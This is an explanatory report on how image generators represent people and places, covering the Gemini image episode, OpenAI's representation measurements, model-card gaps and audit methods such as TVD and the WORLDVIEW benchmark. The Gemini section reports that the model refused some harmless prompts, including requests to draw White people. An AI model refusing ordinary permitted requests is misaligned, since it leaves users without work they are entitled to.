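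Sampling methods leave both the prompt and the trained model alone. An image model of DALL-E 3's type starts from noise and removes it over many steps. One method, classifier guidance, changes the direction of each step:

guided step = s(x) + w ∇ log p(y | x)

Here x is the unfinished picture and s(x) is the change that the model would make by itself. The term p(y | x) is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the picture has property y. The symbol ∇ gives the direction in which the logarithm of that estimate rises fastest, and w sets how strongly to push the picture towards y, or away from it if w is negative.

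OpenAI used classifier guidance in DALL-E 3 only to avoid sexually suggestive pictures. If a filter flagged a picture, the system ran the prompt again and steered away from such content. To vary people, a developer could use the same method to steer each picture towards a randomly chosen group. This would leave the user's prompt unchanged, but what each group looks like would depend on the classifier. If the classifier had learned a narrow range of appearances for a group from its face dataset, the pictures would reflect that narrow range.

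### The Gemini episode of February 2024

Google added a feature for generating pictures of people to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024 and withdrew it about three weeks later. By then, users had circulated generated pictures of Black and Asian soldiers in German uniforms from 1943, and of American founding fathers who were not White. Critics complained that Google had put its politics ahead of historical accuracy, and that Gemini refused to draw White people but would draw other groups on request.

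Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He named two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without allowing for prompts where a range is clearly wrong. The model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan largely accepted the critics' examples, writing that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce exactly that. He did not explain whether the tuning changed the image model or the prompts it received.

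Raghavan also defended the original aim, arguing that Gemini has users all over the world and that someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog probably does not want to see only one ethnicity. Varied pictures can also be more accurate. If 70% of a country's surgeons are men, a generator that always draws the most likely surgeon will draw a man every time, which misrepresents the profession more than a varied set would.

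That argument does not apply to the German soldiers, because almost all of them were White. A rule that varies people everywhere draws their attributes a from one fixed mix, Q(a), whatever the prompt. A better rule would use P(a | prompt), the mix that fits the whole prompt. For someone walking a dog, P is broad, and using Q instead may be tolerable. For a German soldier in 1943, P is concentrated almost entirely on one group, although the prompt does not mention ethnicity. A system that checks only for ethnic terms will wrongly treat this prompt as underspecified.

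Many prompts fall between these two. "A hospital ward in London in 1960" should produce some variety among the staff, because British hospitals had recruited nurses from the Caribbean. An all-White staff every time would be wrong, and so would the mix of people in a present-day American hospital. An exception for famous historical scenes would not be enough, because the system needs information about who worked in that city at that time. It also needs local information for the wedding in Seoul, where adding guests of four or five different ancestries would make the picture less accurate.

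### What OpenAI measured in March 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI introduced an image generator built into GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares it with DALL-E 3 on prompts that mention people without describing them. Some prompts were for one person ("a doctor") and others were for a group ("three construction workers").

| People in the pictures | DALL-E 3, individuals | GPT-4o, individuals | DALL-E 3, groups | GPT-4o, groups |
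|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 86% | 79% | 61% | 56% |
| White | 90% | 67% | 81% | 64% |
| Black | 0% | 19% | 3% | 21% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% | 13% | 4% |
| Indian | 0% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| Latino | 1% | 5% | 2% | 6% |
| Middle Eastern | 2% | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Southeast Asian | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Light-skinned | 90% | 59% | 88% | 62% |

OpenAI also ran each prompt 20 times. Among prompts for individuals, the share that produced more than one race rose from 52% to 85%, and the share that produced more than one gender rose from 35% to 46%. This test is lenient, since a prompt passes if it produces one woman among 20 doctors, yet more than half the prompts for individuals still gave the same gender every time. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the pictures are spread across groups, also rose.

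OpenAI concluded that GPT-4o was less biased than DALL-E 3 on all its metrics. But most of the increase in variety came from a larger share of Black people. The combined share of East Asian, Indian and Southeast Asian people fell from 7% to 4% for individuals, and from 13% to 7% for groups. A user in Seoul who didn't describe the people they wanted was therefore less likely to see someone who looked Korean than with DALL-E 3. The seven racial categories match those of FairFace, one of the datasets that Khan and Fu compared.

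Surprisingly, 90% of the individuals in DALL-E 3's images were White, even though ChatGPT was presumably still revising the prompts, since OpenAI notes that a chat model called DALL-E 3 as a tool. Ferreira's images of judges and pastors from mid-2024 also showed only White men. An instruction to vary people is evidently weak evidence that a system does so. The 86% male figure and the mostly female pictures in the 2023 trial came from different prompts, so they are not necessarily inconsistent. Trial users chose their own prompts, while the 2025 tests used a fixed set that included doctors and construction workers.

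Another test addressed the kind of mistake Gemini had made. It used prompts such as "The founding fathers", for which OpenAI expected no variation, and measured how often the generated people matched that expectation. DALL-E 3 scored 92% and GPT-4o 97%. This shows that a developer can widen the range of people without losing accuracy on the obvious historical cases. The test does not cover prompts like the London hospital, where some variation is right. OpenAI also expected a single answer for "A stereotypical Indian person", so an accurate picture of someone from Nagaland could count as a mistake.

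### What the 2026 documents disclose

In the 2025 addendum, OpenAI promised further work on gender, and it called entropy and the share of prompts with varied results "key metrics" for its progress. Its 2026 documents on image models give neither figure. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) does not evaluate demographic representation. It gives results for nine policy areas, including hate, sexual content and political images, from tests with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. The hate results do not measure representation, because a thousand pictures of doctors could all show White men without any of them breaking a rule.

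OpenAI's *System Card* for ChatGPT Images 2.0 (April 2026) has no such evaluation either. The model introduced a thinking mode, which can search the web and turn a basic prompt into a detailed picture. The system may therefore make more of the decisions about the people in a picture, and neither the user nor an outside auditor can see those decisions.

Google's cards have similar gaps. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (February 2026) and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (June 2026) give scores for qualities such as user preference, visual design and editing. The only kind of diversity they list among their evaluations is stylistic diversity in "non-natural images". Both cards advertise "historically accurate scenes", but neither gives a result for the people in such scenes. For more on safety, they refer readers to the cards for the underlying language models.

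Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) mentions that specialised teams evaluated representation but does not give their findings. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists a newer image model, Nano Banana 2.1, from October 2026.

Outsiders cannot tell from these cards whether the trend of March 2025 continued. OpenAI and Google may still be testing representation, since the Imagen 4 card shows that a company can do so without publishing the results. Independent tests provide some of the missing evidence. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias*, gave 75 gender-neutral prompts about occupations to 13 commercial models and had a language model score the 965 resulting pictures. The models amplified occupational gender stereotypes. Contreras works for a company that evaluates AI systems and so has a commercial interest in such tests, but the study compares many developers'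 models on the same prompts, which the developers' own cards do not do for representation.

### Whether to vary people, and over which groups

People arguing about Gemini mixed up two questions: whether a system should vary people when the prompt doesn't specify who they are, and which groups it should include and in what proportions. Google and its critics disagreed less about the first question than the row suggested, at least for historical scenes, since Raghavan agreed that some prompts should not produce a range of people. When a prompt asks only for a person walking a dog, no option is neutral, because always drawing the most likely person is also a decision about whom to show.

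People who agree that generated images should show a variety of people can still disagree about which groups to include. For the wedding in Seoul, an instruction to vary descent and gender would mainly add foreigners. The couple's age, wealth and religion could stay the same in every picture, although a Korean viewer would expect these to vary. The instruction would suit São Paulo better because Brazilians vary widely in skin colour, but Brazil's own categories differ from the seven that OpenAI counted.

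Developers also choose what proportion of the generated people belongs to each group. Equal shares for the seven groups would make about 14% of people White and 14% Southeast Asian. Matching the world's population would make more than half of them East, South or Southeast Asian. Matching a country's doctors, or its whole population, would give different proportions. A developer can describe any of these mixes as diverse, so the term doesn't help in choosing between them.

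OpenAI wrote in 2025 that no single balance is correct, and that it eventually wants underspecified prompts to produce images "more localized to any one user's particular location". This would suit a user in Seoul who wants a picture of a Korean wedding, but not one who wants a picture of Lagos.

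## Comparing generated people with real populations

To judge whether a system shows the right people, an auditor has to decide what mix of people would be right and measure how far the pictures depart from it. An audit usually has five steps:

1. Fix the prompts, such as "a photo of a nurse", and use the same wording for every model.
2. Generate many pictures from each prompt, because each run can produce a different person.
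3. Label the person in each picture, usually with a classifier, and work out each group's share.
4. Choose a target distribution, such as a country's census.
5. Calculate the distance between the pictures and the target.

A common measure for the last step is total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the group shares:

TVD(p, q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is group i's share of the pictures and qᵢ is its share of the target. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means no group appears in both the pictures and the target. A distance of 0.3 means 30% of the pictures would have to show someone from a different group to match the target.

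Shannon entropy, which OpenAI used in its 2025 tests, needs no target:

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is zero if every picture shows the same group and highest if all groups have equal shares. It doesn't depend on which group has which share. If a generator swapped the shares of a country's largest and smallest groups, its entropy would not change, so high entropy doesn't guarantee that the pictures match the population.

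### An example with three groups

Imagine a country where 90% of people belong to group A, 8% to group B and 2% to group C. A generator that draws all three equally often has the highest possible entropy, about 1.58 bits, but is a long way from the population:

½ (|0.33 − 0.90| + |0.33 − 0.08| + |0.33 − 0.02|) ≈ 0.57

A faithful generator would instead pick each person at random in proportion to the population. Its expected error is zero for every group, and over enough pictures the shares settle at 90%, 8% and 2%. But most users see only a few pictures. If a service returns four at a time, the chance that all four show group A is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Only about 8% of sets include anyone from group C, so a user from that group could reasonably conclude that the system never draws people like them.

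Quotas would not solve this. *Who Defines Fairness?* (Nizam and Davis, 2026) describes a tool that divides a batch of pictures between groups in proportion to a target, rounding to whole pictures. For a batch of four pictures of this country, the tool would draw only people from group A every time.

Chance also affects audits. With 100 pictures, even the faithful generator would typically score about 0.03 rather than 0, and 13% of such batches would contain nobody from group C. Auditors should therefore say in advance how small a distance has to be to pass. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) report in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* that few do. In one study they describe, 8 of 43 occupations came within five percentage points of US workforce figures. For a group that makes up about half the pictures, an auditor would need roughly 400 pictures per occupation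 just to get the margin of error down to five points.

### Four possible targets

Suppose that the imaginary country's nurses are 70% A, 25% B and 5% C, and that the world's population is 10% A, 30% B and 60% C. The table shows how far three generators would be from four possible targets for "a nurse":

| What the generator draws | Entropy (bits) | Equal shares | National population | Country's nurses | World population |
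|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only group A | 0 | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| National shares | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Equal shares | 1.58 | 0 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

The generator that never draws a minority has a smaller total variation distance (TVD) from both the national population and the nurses than the one that draws equal shares. TVD measures the share of pictures that would have to change group to match the real population, and leaving out two small groups adds little to that share. An auditor who cares about small groups disappearing has to check for that separately.

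Giving each group an equal share of the generated people is a convenient target because it needs no population data and makes every listed group visible. But the target depends on how the groups are divided. If one of three groups were split in two, the target for each of the others would fall from a third to a quarter, even though those groups had not changed.

Whether a model looks biased can depend on whether its outputs are compared with a national population or the world's. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 neutral portraits with each of eight models, four Western and four Chinese. White people make up about 11% of the world by their estimate, but over 80% of the faces from three of the models. This overrepresentation shrank when they compared the Western models with the populations of the United States and Europe. Most of the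 Chinese models produced a smaller share of Asian faces than China's population would predict. But young adults were heavily overrepresented whichever population Wei and colleagues used, and in six models more than 80% of the faces looked 20 to 39 years old.

An occupation's workforce is the most specific of the four targets. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared four generations of Stable Diffusion with US labour statistics for 20 occupations. Women's share of the pictures was on average 20 to 31 percentage points too low, depending on the model. But matching a prompt to an official category can be difficult. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (about 29% of whom are women in the US figures) or a housekeeper (about 89%), so Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. Women made up 8% to 20% of the cleaners pictured, which is too low for either job, but the size of the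 error depends heavily on which figure is used for comparison.

Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026), in *BAFIS*, reached a different conclusion using German statistics. They tested five models with German and English prompts and did not find that the models exaggerated the gender imbalances in Germany's workforce. In technical jobs, four of the five showed a smaller male majority than the employment figures did. Both studies included Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, but Klassert and colleagues compared broad sectors rather than single occupations, so the national figures may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

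Workforce figures also reflect past discrimination, so a target based on them does too. About 5% of US lawyers are Black, and if a generator matched this exactly, a child looking for pictures of lawyers would see very few Black ones. Using world population as the target avoids tying it to one country's history, but pictures of a hospital in Seoul would then show staff from all over the world. Nizam and Davis let the user choose equal shares, a country's figures or global ones. A language model looks up the statistics and records its sources and its confidence in them.

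### The US proxy audit

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts that never mention race but contain something correlated with it. This approach comes from US discrimination law, where evidence of racial bias can include things such as a lender's treatment of certain neighbourhoods. The audit used 50 occupations, 50 places and 50 surnames, in prompts such as "A person from Baltimore". Three inexpensive models each generated 100 pictures per prompt, for a total of 45,000. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled each person White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino or other, and the researchers compared the shares with US census data for that job, place or name.

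| Average distance from census data | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations | 0.330 | 0.313 | 0.420 |
| Places | 0.299 | 0.325 | 0.412 |
| Surnames | 0.302 | 0.299 | 0.523 |
| Overall | 0.310 | 0.312 | 0.452 |

Flux Schnell and Imagen 4 Fast are effectively tied, but Imagen drew fewer Black people and fell short of the census figure on every prompt where more than 5% of the real people are Black. Stable Diffusion came last partly because it drew so many Asian people, though this would have brought it closer to a target based on the world's population. All three models did well on surnames strongly tied to a national origin, with distances below 0.1 for "Schmidt", "Chen" and "Kim". They did worse on "Charles", a surname with a relatively high proportion of Black bearers, because they drew too few Black people for it.

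Mucher and colleagues do not argue that generators should match the census, and they acknowledge that another country would need its own proxies and reference data. It would also need different labels. Brazil would be one of the easier places to run the audit because its statistics office publishes detailed figures on colour or race. But Brazilians describe their own colour in the census, while a labelling model would infer it from faces.

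Surnames would be a good way to test for caste bias in India, but the country has no official table of each surname's caste make-up, and a labelling model could not see caste in a face. The audit's prompts also ask for a plain background and the style of an ID photo, which makes faces easier to label but removes most of the surroundings that revealed caste bias in Gemini's pictures. Surnames would be nearly useless in South Korea, where more than 40% of people are named Kim, Lee or Park. In France, an auditor would have to replace race with something like country of birth.

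### What two commercial models draw for "a person"

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 in the versions available on 28 January 2026. Each model drew 400 pictures for each of four prompts that say nothing about the person, which came to 3,200 pictures. The table shows the percentage that a classifier labelled as men:

| Prompt | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
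|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 13.5% | 99.2% |
| "a person" | 1.0% | 63.7% |
| "an individual" | 10.2% | 92.0% |
| "someone" | 0.5% | 27.5% |
| All four | 6.3% | 70.6% |

An audit of GPT Image 1.5 would have found a bias towards women if its prompts used only "someone", but almost no women if they used only "a human being". Pooling models is just as misleading. Gemini and GPT Image together drew 61.5% women, a distance of about 0.12 from equal numbers, but separately, Gemini's distance was 0.44 and GPT Image's was 0.21.

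The two models' results for race were similar. The classifier labelled 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT Image's as White, and none of Gemini's 1,600 as Black. Balestri did not compare these shares with a population, but TVD is always at least as large as the gap for any single group. The TVD for each model is therefore at least 0.38 against the US population, which was 57.8% non-Hispanic White in 2020, and at least 0.85 against the world estimate by Wei and colleagues.

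In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-4o in March 2025, 67% of the generated people were White. Because the prompts were different, the comparison does not prove that OpenAI's newer model is less varied, but it also does not suggest that the improvement OpenAI reported in 2025 has continued.

### Scoring stereotypes against real distributions

TVD treats too many and too few as the same kind of error, whereas a stereotype has a direction. If a model draws mostly female doctors, its pictures are unbalanced but do not repeat the stereotype that doctors are men. Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *OASIS Uncovers*, therefore count only the excess of a stereotypical feature:

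stereotype score = max(0, share in the pictures − share in reality)

Their toolkit, OASIS, asks a language model to list possible stereotypes for a nationality and then uses CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, to find them. The researchers generated 2,000 pictures per nationality with each of three models. These are some of the results for two of the models:

| Feature | Real share used | Stable Diffusion 3: share (score) | FLUX.1: share (score) |
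|---|---|---|---|
| Turban, Iranian person | 0.2% | 69.0% (68.8) | 38.2% (38.0) |
| Moustache, Mexican person | 25% | 34.1% (9.1) | 84.7% (59.7) |
| Sombrero, Mexican person | 50% | 17.6% (0) | 58.6% (8.6) |

The turban result is convincing because the gap is too large for any plausible error in the real figure to close. The sombrero result is unconvincing because OASIS assumes a share of 50% when it has no good statistics for something people choose to wear. Stable Diffusion 3 therefore gets a perfect score even though it puts a sombrero on more than one in six of the Mexicans it generates. If 1% of Mexicans wore one on an ordinary day, the two scores would be about 17 and 58. The moustache figure is also partly a guess, since it is based on the assumption that half of Mexican men have one.

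The 50% rule does the most damage in countries with few surveys, because more of their features get the default value. Even a rough estimate from people who live there would be better than assuming that half the population wears festival clothing.

### When the labels are wrong

All these audits rely on a model to label the people in the pictures. Racial labels vary between societies and datasets, so two classifiers may label the same person differently. Mucher and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with those of two members of their team on 300 pictures. Average agreement (kappa) was 0.715 between Gemini and the humans, compared with 0.786 between the two humans. For the Hispanic label, agreement among all three was only 0.463. Gemini often applied it to people the humans labelled White, so the distances in the audit partly reflect how Gemini assigns that label.

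Accurate classifiers can still produce bad totals, as *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) showed. The error depends on how accurate the classifier is for each group and on how large the groups are:

measured share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Here p is the group's true share, a is the proportion of its members the classifier recognises, and b is the proportion of everyone else it wrongly adds to the group. Suppose a classifier recognises 97% of group C in the imaginary country and wrongly adds 3% of the others. If group C makes up 2% of the pictures, the classifier will report 4.9%. If the generator never draws group C, the classifier will still report 3%, and the audit will show the group as slightly overrepresented.

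Merging categories makes labels more reliable but less useful. Wei and colleagues found that their classifier struggled with Indian and Latino faces, and that human raters also confused Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces. The researchers combined the three groups under "Others". This was reasonable for measuring how many White faces the models generated, but replacing every Indian face with a Latino one would not change the result.

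Nizam and Davis measure skin tone rather than infer race from faces, but the official statistics they use as targets record race. They can calculate the distance between the generated people and a target only when the target is itself a mix of skin tones. For the census-based targets, they report only whether skin tones moved in the expected direction.

### When the statistics are missing or political

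Official population figures can leave out groups that an auditor needs to check. Nigeria's last census, in 2006, omitted ethnicity and religion because the numbers were contentious. Nigerians chose these identities most often when van Liemt and colleagues asked what matters to their culture, but an auditor checking generated pictures of a Lagos wedding has no census figures for them. India's Scheduled Caste figures exclude Christians and Muslims, so a generator's output could match those figures exactly without ever showing a Dalit Christian.

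World figures are even more approximate. No global count of people by race exists, so Wei and colleagues assigned the whole population of most countries to one racial group, counting Europeans as White and everyone in sub-Saharan Africa as Black. For the United States and Canada, they used census figures to divide the population by race. Their estimate is good enough to show that a model that generates 90% White faces does not resemble the world, but it is too rough to confirm a difference of a few percentage points.

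### What matching totals can hide

A generator can match the totals for sex, age and race and still leave out a combination of them. In the neutral portraits by Wei and colleagues, 36% of the people the model FLUX drew were female and 8.8% were Black, but only 1.9% were young Black women. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew Black people 13.9% of the time and young Black women 0.6% of the time. If sex, age and race had been independent in its pictures, young Black women would have appeared 2.3% of the time. On average, 16 or 17 of the 24 possible combinations of two sexes, four racial groups and three age bands each made up less than 1% of a model's pictures.

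Generators can also meet a target by drawing the same few faces repeatedly. Mucher and colleagues measured how similar faces were within each racial group and found that Black faces resembled one another most in all three models. Stable Diffusion drew nearly identical faces for "A person from Oakland" and "A person from Queens". OASIS scores variety separately because a model that alternated between one male and one female doctor could get a perfect stereotype score. Dehdashtian and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 had reduced some stereotypes but tended to produce less varied pictures.

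Totals also leave out what the people are doing. A set of Indian street scenes could contain the correct proportion of Dalits but show every one of them holding a broom, as Gemini did with the lower-caste man in the pictures Singh and colleagues generated. To detect this, an auditor would have to label jobs, clothes and surroundings too, and compare them between groups.

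## What happens when a prompt names a country

If a system keeps showing the wrong society, the user can name the right country in the prompt. The system then has to show that place through clothes, buildings and scenery as well as people, and it often uses clichés. When Urman and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 for "an opposition politician in Australia", prompt revision added the Sydney Opera House and a koala in a eucalyptus tree. A request in Arabic for a person doing sports in Egypt became a run along the Nile with the pyramids in the background. GPT-Image 1.5 gave "a lawyer in Finland" snow-dusted buildings and a Finnish flag motif.

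One snowy picture of Finland proves little, because it snows there. It takes a large set of prompts on different topics to find out whether snow also appears in pictures of Finnish kitchens, elections and advertising.

### The WORLDVIEW benchmark

These examples come from WORLDVIEW, a benchmark that Urman and colleagues published in September 2026. It starts from 280 short English prompts about everyday situations, 20 in each of 14 areas such as housing, work, religion and policing. Researchers from 12 national backgrounds wrote the prompts together to avoid building in a Western view of what is ordinary.

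Each of the 280 prompts has 32 versions, which makes 8,960 in total. One version is in English and names no place. The other 31 each name a place and are written in a language used there, so "a living room in Italy" is in Italian. Some places appear in several languages. Switzerland, for example, has German, French and Italian versions.

Urman and colleagues gave all the prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image 1.5 in April 2026, and collected the revised prompts as well as the pictures. They could only audit systems that return their revised prompts, so they had to drop xAI's, which stopped doing so in about March 2026. GPT-Image lets the customer choose which language model rewrites the prompt, and the researchers picked gpt-5.4-nano to save money. The GPT-Image results therefore apply to that combination, and a larger rewriting model might behave differently.

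### How far a named country moves the prompt from the default

Markedness measures how much the revised prompt changes when the user names a place:

markedness = 1 − cos(e(p, no place), e(p, place))

Here p is one of the 280 prompts, and e turns its revised version into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine (cos) is 1 if two lists point in the same direction, so a markedness of 0 means that naming the place made no difference. A place's score is the average over its prompts.

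The United States scored lowest in all three systems (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35) and then Germany. Finnish prompts about Finland scored highest, at up to 0.47 with DALL-E 3, and the Middle Eastern and North African places scored nearly as high. The order of the places was broadly similar across the three systems.

A high score is not a fault, because a living room in Egypt should differ from one in no particular country. A system that ignored the word "Egypt" would score zero. The important result is how scores differ between countries. Adding "in the United States" changes the prompt least because the system's default is already close to American. Even the American score is probably partly chance, since a language model seldom rewrites a prompt the same way twice. Rerunning the prompts that name no place would show how much of the score is chance.

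### How often the same words come back

A revised prompt can move a long way from the default and still suit its topic, so markedness does not reveal whether a system keeps repeating the same few features. To measure this cultural flattening, Urman and colleagues took the words that each system had inserted, removed place names, and weighted the rest with TF-IDF, a standard formula that favours words that are common for one place and rare for the others. They then worked out two shares:

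- prevalence: of all the different words inserted for a place, the share that are distinctive, meaning that their weight is in the top quarter for that system
- spread: of all the prompts for a place, the share that contain at least one of its ten most distinctive words

The flattening score is the average of the two:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Finland and Switzerland scored highest. Swedish prompts about Finland reached 0.55 with GPT-Image, and Switzerland generally scored above 0.48 in all three of its languages. In these cases, at least one of ten words such as "snow", "alpine" or "chalet" appeared in 77% to 96% of the 280 prompts, or roughly 215 to 270. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

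The table gives the four most distinctive words for some of the places:

| Place and language | DALL-E 3 | Imagen 4 | GPT-Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, Finnish | winter, snow, lake, northern | pine, nordic, snow, birch | nordic, snowy, winter, snow |
| Switzerland, German | alps, chalet, alpine, snow | alps, chalet, snow, alpine | alps, alpine, mountain, snow |
| Egypt, Arabic | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas | pyramid, palm, arab, desert |
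| Mexico, Spanish | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel | picado, papel, mariachi, colonial | picado, papel, talavera, mural |
| Germany, German | timber, pretzel, beer, stein | timber, pretzel, stein, bratwurst | timber, european, pretzel, autumn |
| United States, English | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead |

Pyramids top the list of distinctive words for Egypt in all three systems. Sombreros are among the ten most distinctive words for Mexico in DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4, but not in GPT-Image, whose list includes cut-paper bunting (*papel picado*) and Talavera pottery. Urman and colleagues judged whether the words were stereotypical by reading the lists, and few people would dispute that sombreros are a stereotype of Mexico.

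But the lists alone cannot show flattening. Germany's beer and pretzels are as clichéd as Switzerland's chalets, yet Germany has one of the lowest scores because its distinctive words appear mostly with prompts where they fit, while Switzerland's appear almost everywhere.

Images can stereotype a country without demeaning it. In *Back to the Communities*, Swiss evaluators found every generated picture of their country stereotypical but none demeaning.

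### A problem with the average

Urman and colleagues write that a place is flattened only if prevalence and spread are both high. They say they chose the arithmetic mean to penalise places that are high on one and low on the other. The arithmetic mean does no such thing, as two invented places show:

| | Prevalence | Spread | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided place | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
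| Balanced place | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The arithmetic mean of prevalence and spread ranks the place with one high and one low value as more flattened. The geometric mean, √(prevalence × spread), reverses the order because a low value on either part reduces the score more.

This affects the main result, because Finland and Switzerland rank at the top because of their spread. Only 15% to 22% of the words inserted for them are distinctive, slightly below the overall average of about a quarter that the cut-off produces. Urman and colleagues checked that the ranking holds with other cut-offs and other numbers of top words, but they did not try another way of averaging.

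Reporting the spread instead of the average would be simpler, because a country is reduced to a few stock images when nearly all its prompts contain snow, pines or a chalet, even if the rest of their vocabulary is unremarkable.

### Language and place change together

The prompts that name no place are all in English, but only four of the 31 sets that name a place are in English (those for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India). In the other 27, the language changes along with the place, so the high markedness of Finnish prompts about Finland might come partly from the language.

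Language alone can certainly change a picture. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, tested seven open image models with prompts such as "A photo of a German person". They used 171 cultural identities and had native speakers translate the prompts into 13 languages besides English, so that a model might receive a request in Finnish for a picture of an Egyptian. They scored each picture by whether it looked more like the identity or the language:

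score = cos(picture, average for the identity) − cos(picture, average for the language)

A negative score means that the language had the stronger influence. Six of the seven models had slightly negative averages (−0.007 to −0.048). Finnish prompts often produced snowy forests, regardless of the person requested, and more than 68% of one Stable Diffusion model's pictures for Finnish prompts contained trees. More than 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures for Amharic prompts showed features such as sand, bush or arid land.

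Most of these models learned mainly from English captions and receive the user's words directly, but some systems revise the prompt first. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 revised every prompt into English, so their image models never received any Finnish, although the Finnish might still have influenced the revision. GPT-Image often kept the user's language, so Urman and colleagues had to machine-translate those prompts back into English. The translation left errors among GPT-Image's most distinctive words for each country, such as "henkil", a fragment of the Finnish word for "person", for Finland, and "information" and "locate" for China. Such errors may make a country look more distinctive than it is.

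WORLDVIEW contains some evidence that place matters more than language. Germany, with prompts in German, was less marked than Australia and India were with prompts in English. Switzerland's distinctive words are almost the same in all three of its languages, while prompts in French produce chalets for Switzerland, baguettes for France, mosaics and mint for Morocco, and tropical vegetation for Cameroon. Confounding language with place therefore casts more doubt on the exact ranking by markedness than on the finding that Finland and Switzerland are flattened. The obvious test, asking for "a lawyer in Finland" in English, is missing.

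### Testing whether prompt revision causes the stereotypes

A koala in the revised prompt does not prove that revision put the koala in the picture, because the image model might have drawn one anyway. Urman and colleagues therefore took two image models that do no rewriting, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They gave each model the original prompts and GPT-Image's revised versions, with all other settings the same. A vision-language model then described every picture, and the researchers compared how often certain words appeared in the descriptions:

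| Place and word | Flux 2: original | Flux 2: revised | SDXL: original | SDXL: revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, "union" (as in Union Jack) | 11.7% | 40.1% | 2.2% | 18.2% |
| UK, "decker" (as in double-decker) | 5.5% | 16.1% | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Australia, "desert" | 0.0% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| Australia, "opus" | 1.8% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |

The software presumably turned "opera" into "opus" when it reduced words to their dictionary forms, so "opus" points to the Sydney Opera House. Since only the prompt differed, revising it must have caused these increases. For the United States, the original prompts produced no culturally distinctive words, while the revised ones led to references to diners and suburbs.

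India is a partial exception. The image models already drew bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts. Rewriting the prompts added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (floor patterns made for festivals). With SDXL, India's median markedness rose only from 0.775 to 0.780. Fixing only the rewriting step would remove many British flags but leave much of the Indian stereotype.

The word counts are the strongest part of this evidence. Markedness in the pictures also rose, but with Flux 2 it rose most for the United States, where revision adds the fewest stereotypes. Some of the increase may come from longer prompts with more detail of every kind. Some of the flattening scores for these pictures are above 1 (the United Kingdom reached 1.29 with Flux 2), which is impossible for an average of two shares. This part of the study evidently used a different scale, so only the relative changes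 are usable. The scores rose by about 52% for the United Kingdom and 2% for India.

The test covers only the four English-speaking places because prompt language affects what image models draw. With prompts in Finnish or Arabic, Urman and colleagues could not have separated the effect of revision from that of language. But this restriction leaves out the countries with the most striking results, including Finland, Egypt and Mexico.

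To partly fill the gap, they added a case study of Switzerland with three versions of each prompt:

1. the prompt in German, French or Italian, without revision
2. the prompt in English with "in Switzerland" added, without revision
3. GPT-Image's revision of the English prompt

Revising the English prompt added words such as "lederhosen" and "fondue", while changing the language added words with no obvious link to Switzerland, such as "billboard" and "stovetop". This suggests that the Alpine clichés came from revision. With SDXL, the median distance from the default was 0.78 for revision and 0.85 to 0.89 for revision and language together. Without a figure for language alone, it is unclear how much each change contributed. The claim that revision causes the clichés is still an extrapolation for Egypt and Mexico.

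Prompt revision introduces only some of the clichés in the commercial systems' pictures. On average, 33% to 46% of the words that were distinctive in descriptions of the pictures were also distinctive in the revised prompts. Most of the rest presumably came from the image models.

### Traditional dress in everyday activities

WORLDVIEW counts words, whereas *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025) looks at what people wear in generated pictures. Alsudais had DALL-E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview draw people from 206 countries doing five ordinary things, with one picture for each combination of country, activity and model, or 2,060 in total. Alsudais labelled 28.4% of the pictures "traditional", meaning that at least one person in them appeared to be wearing traditional dress.

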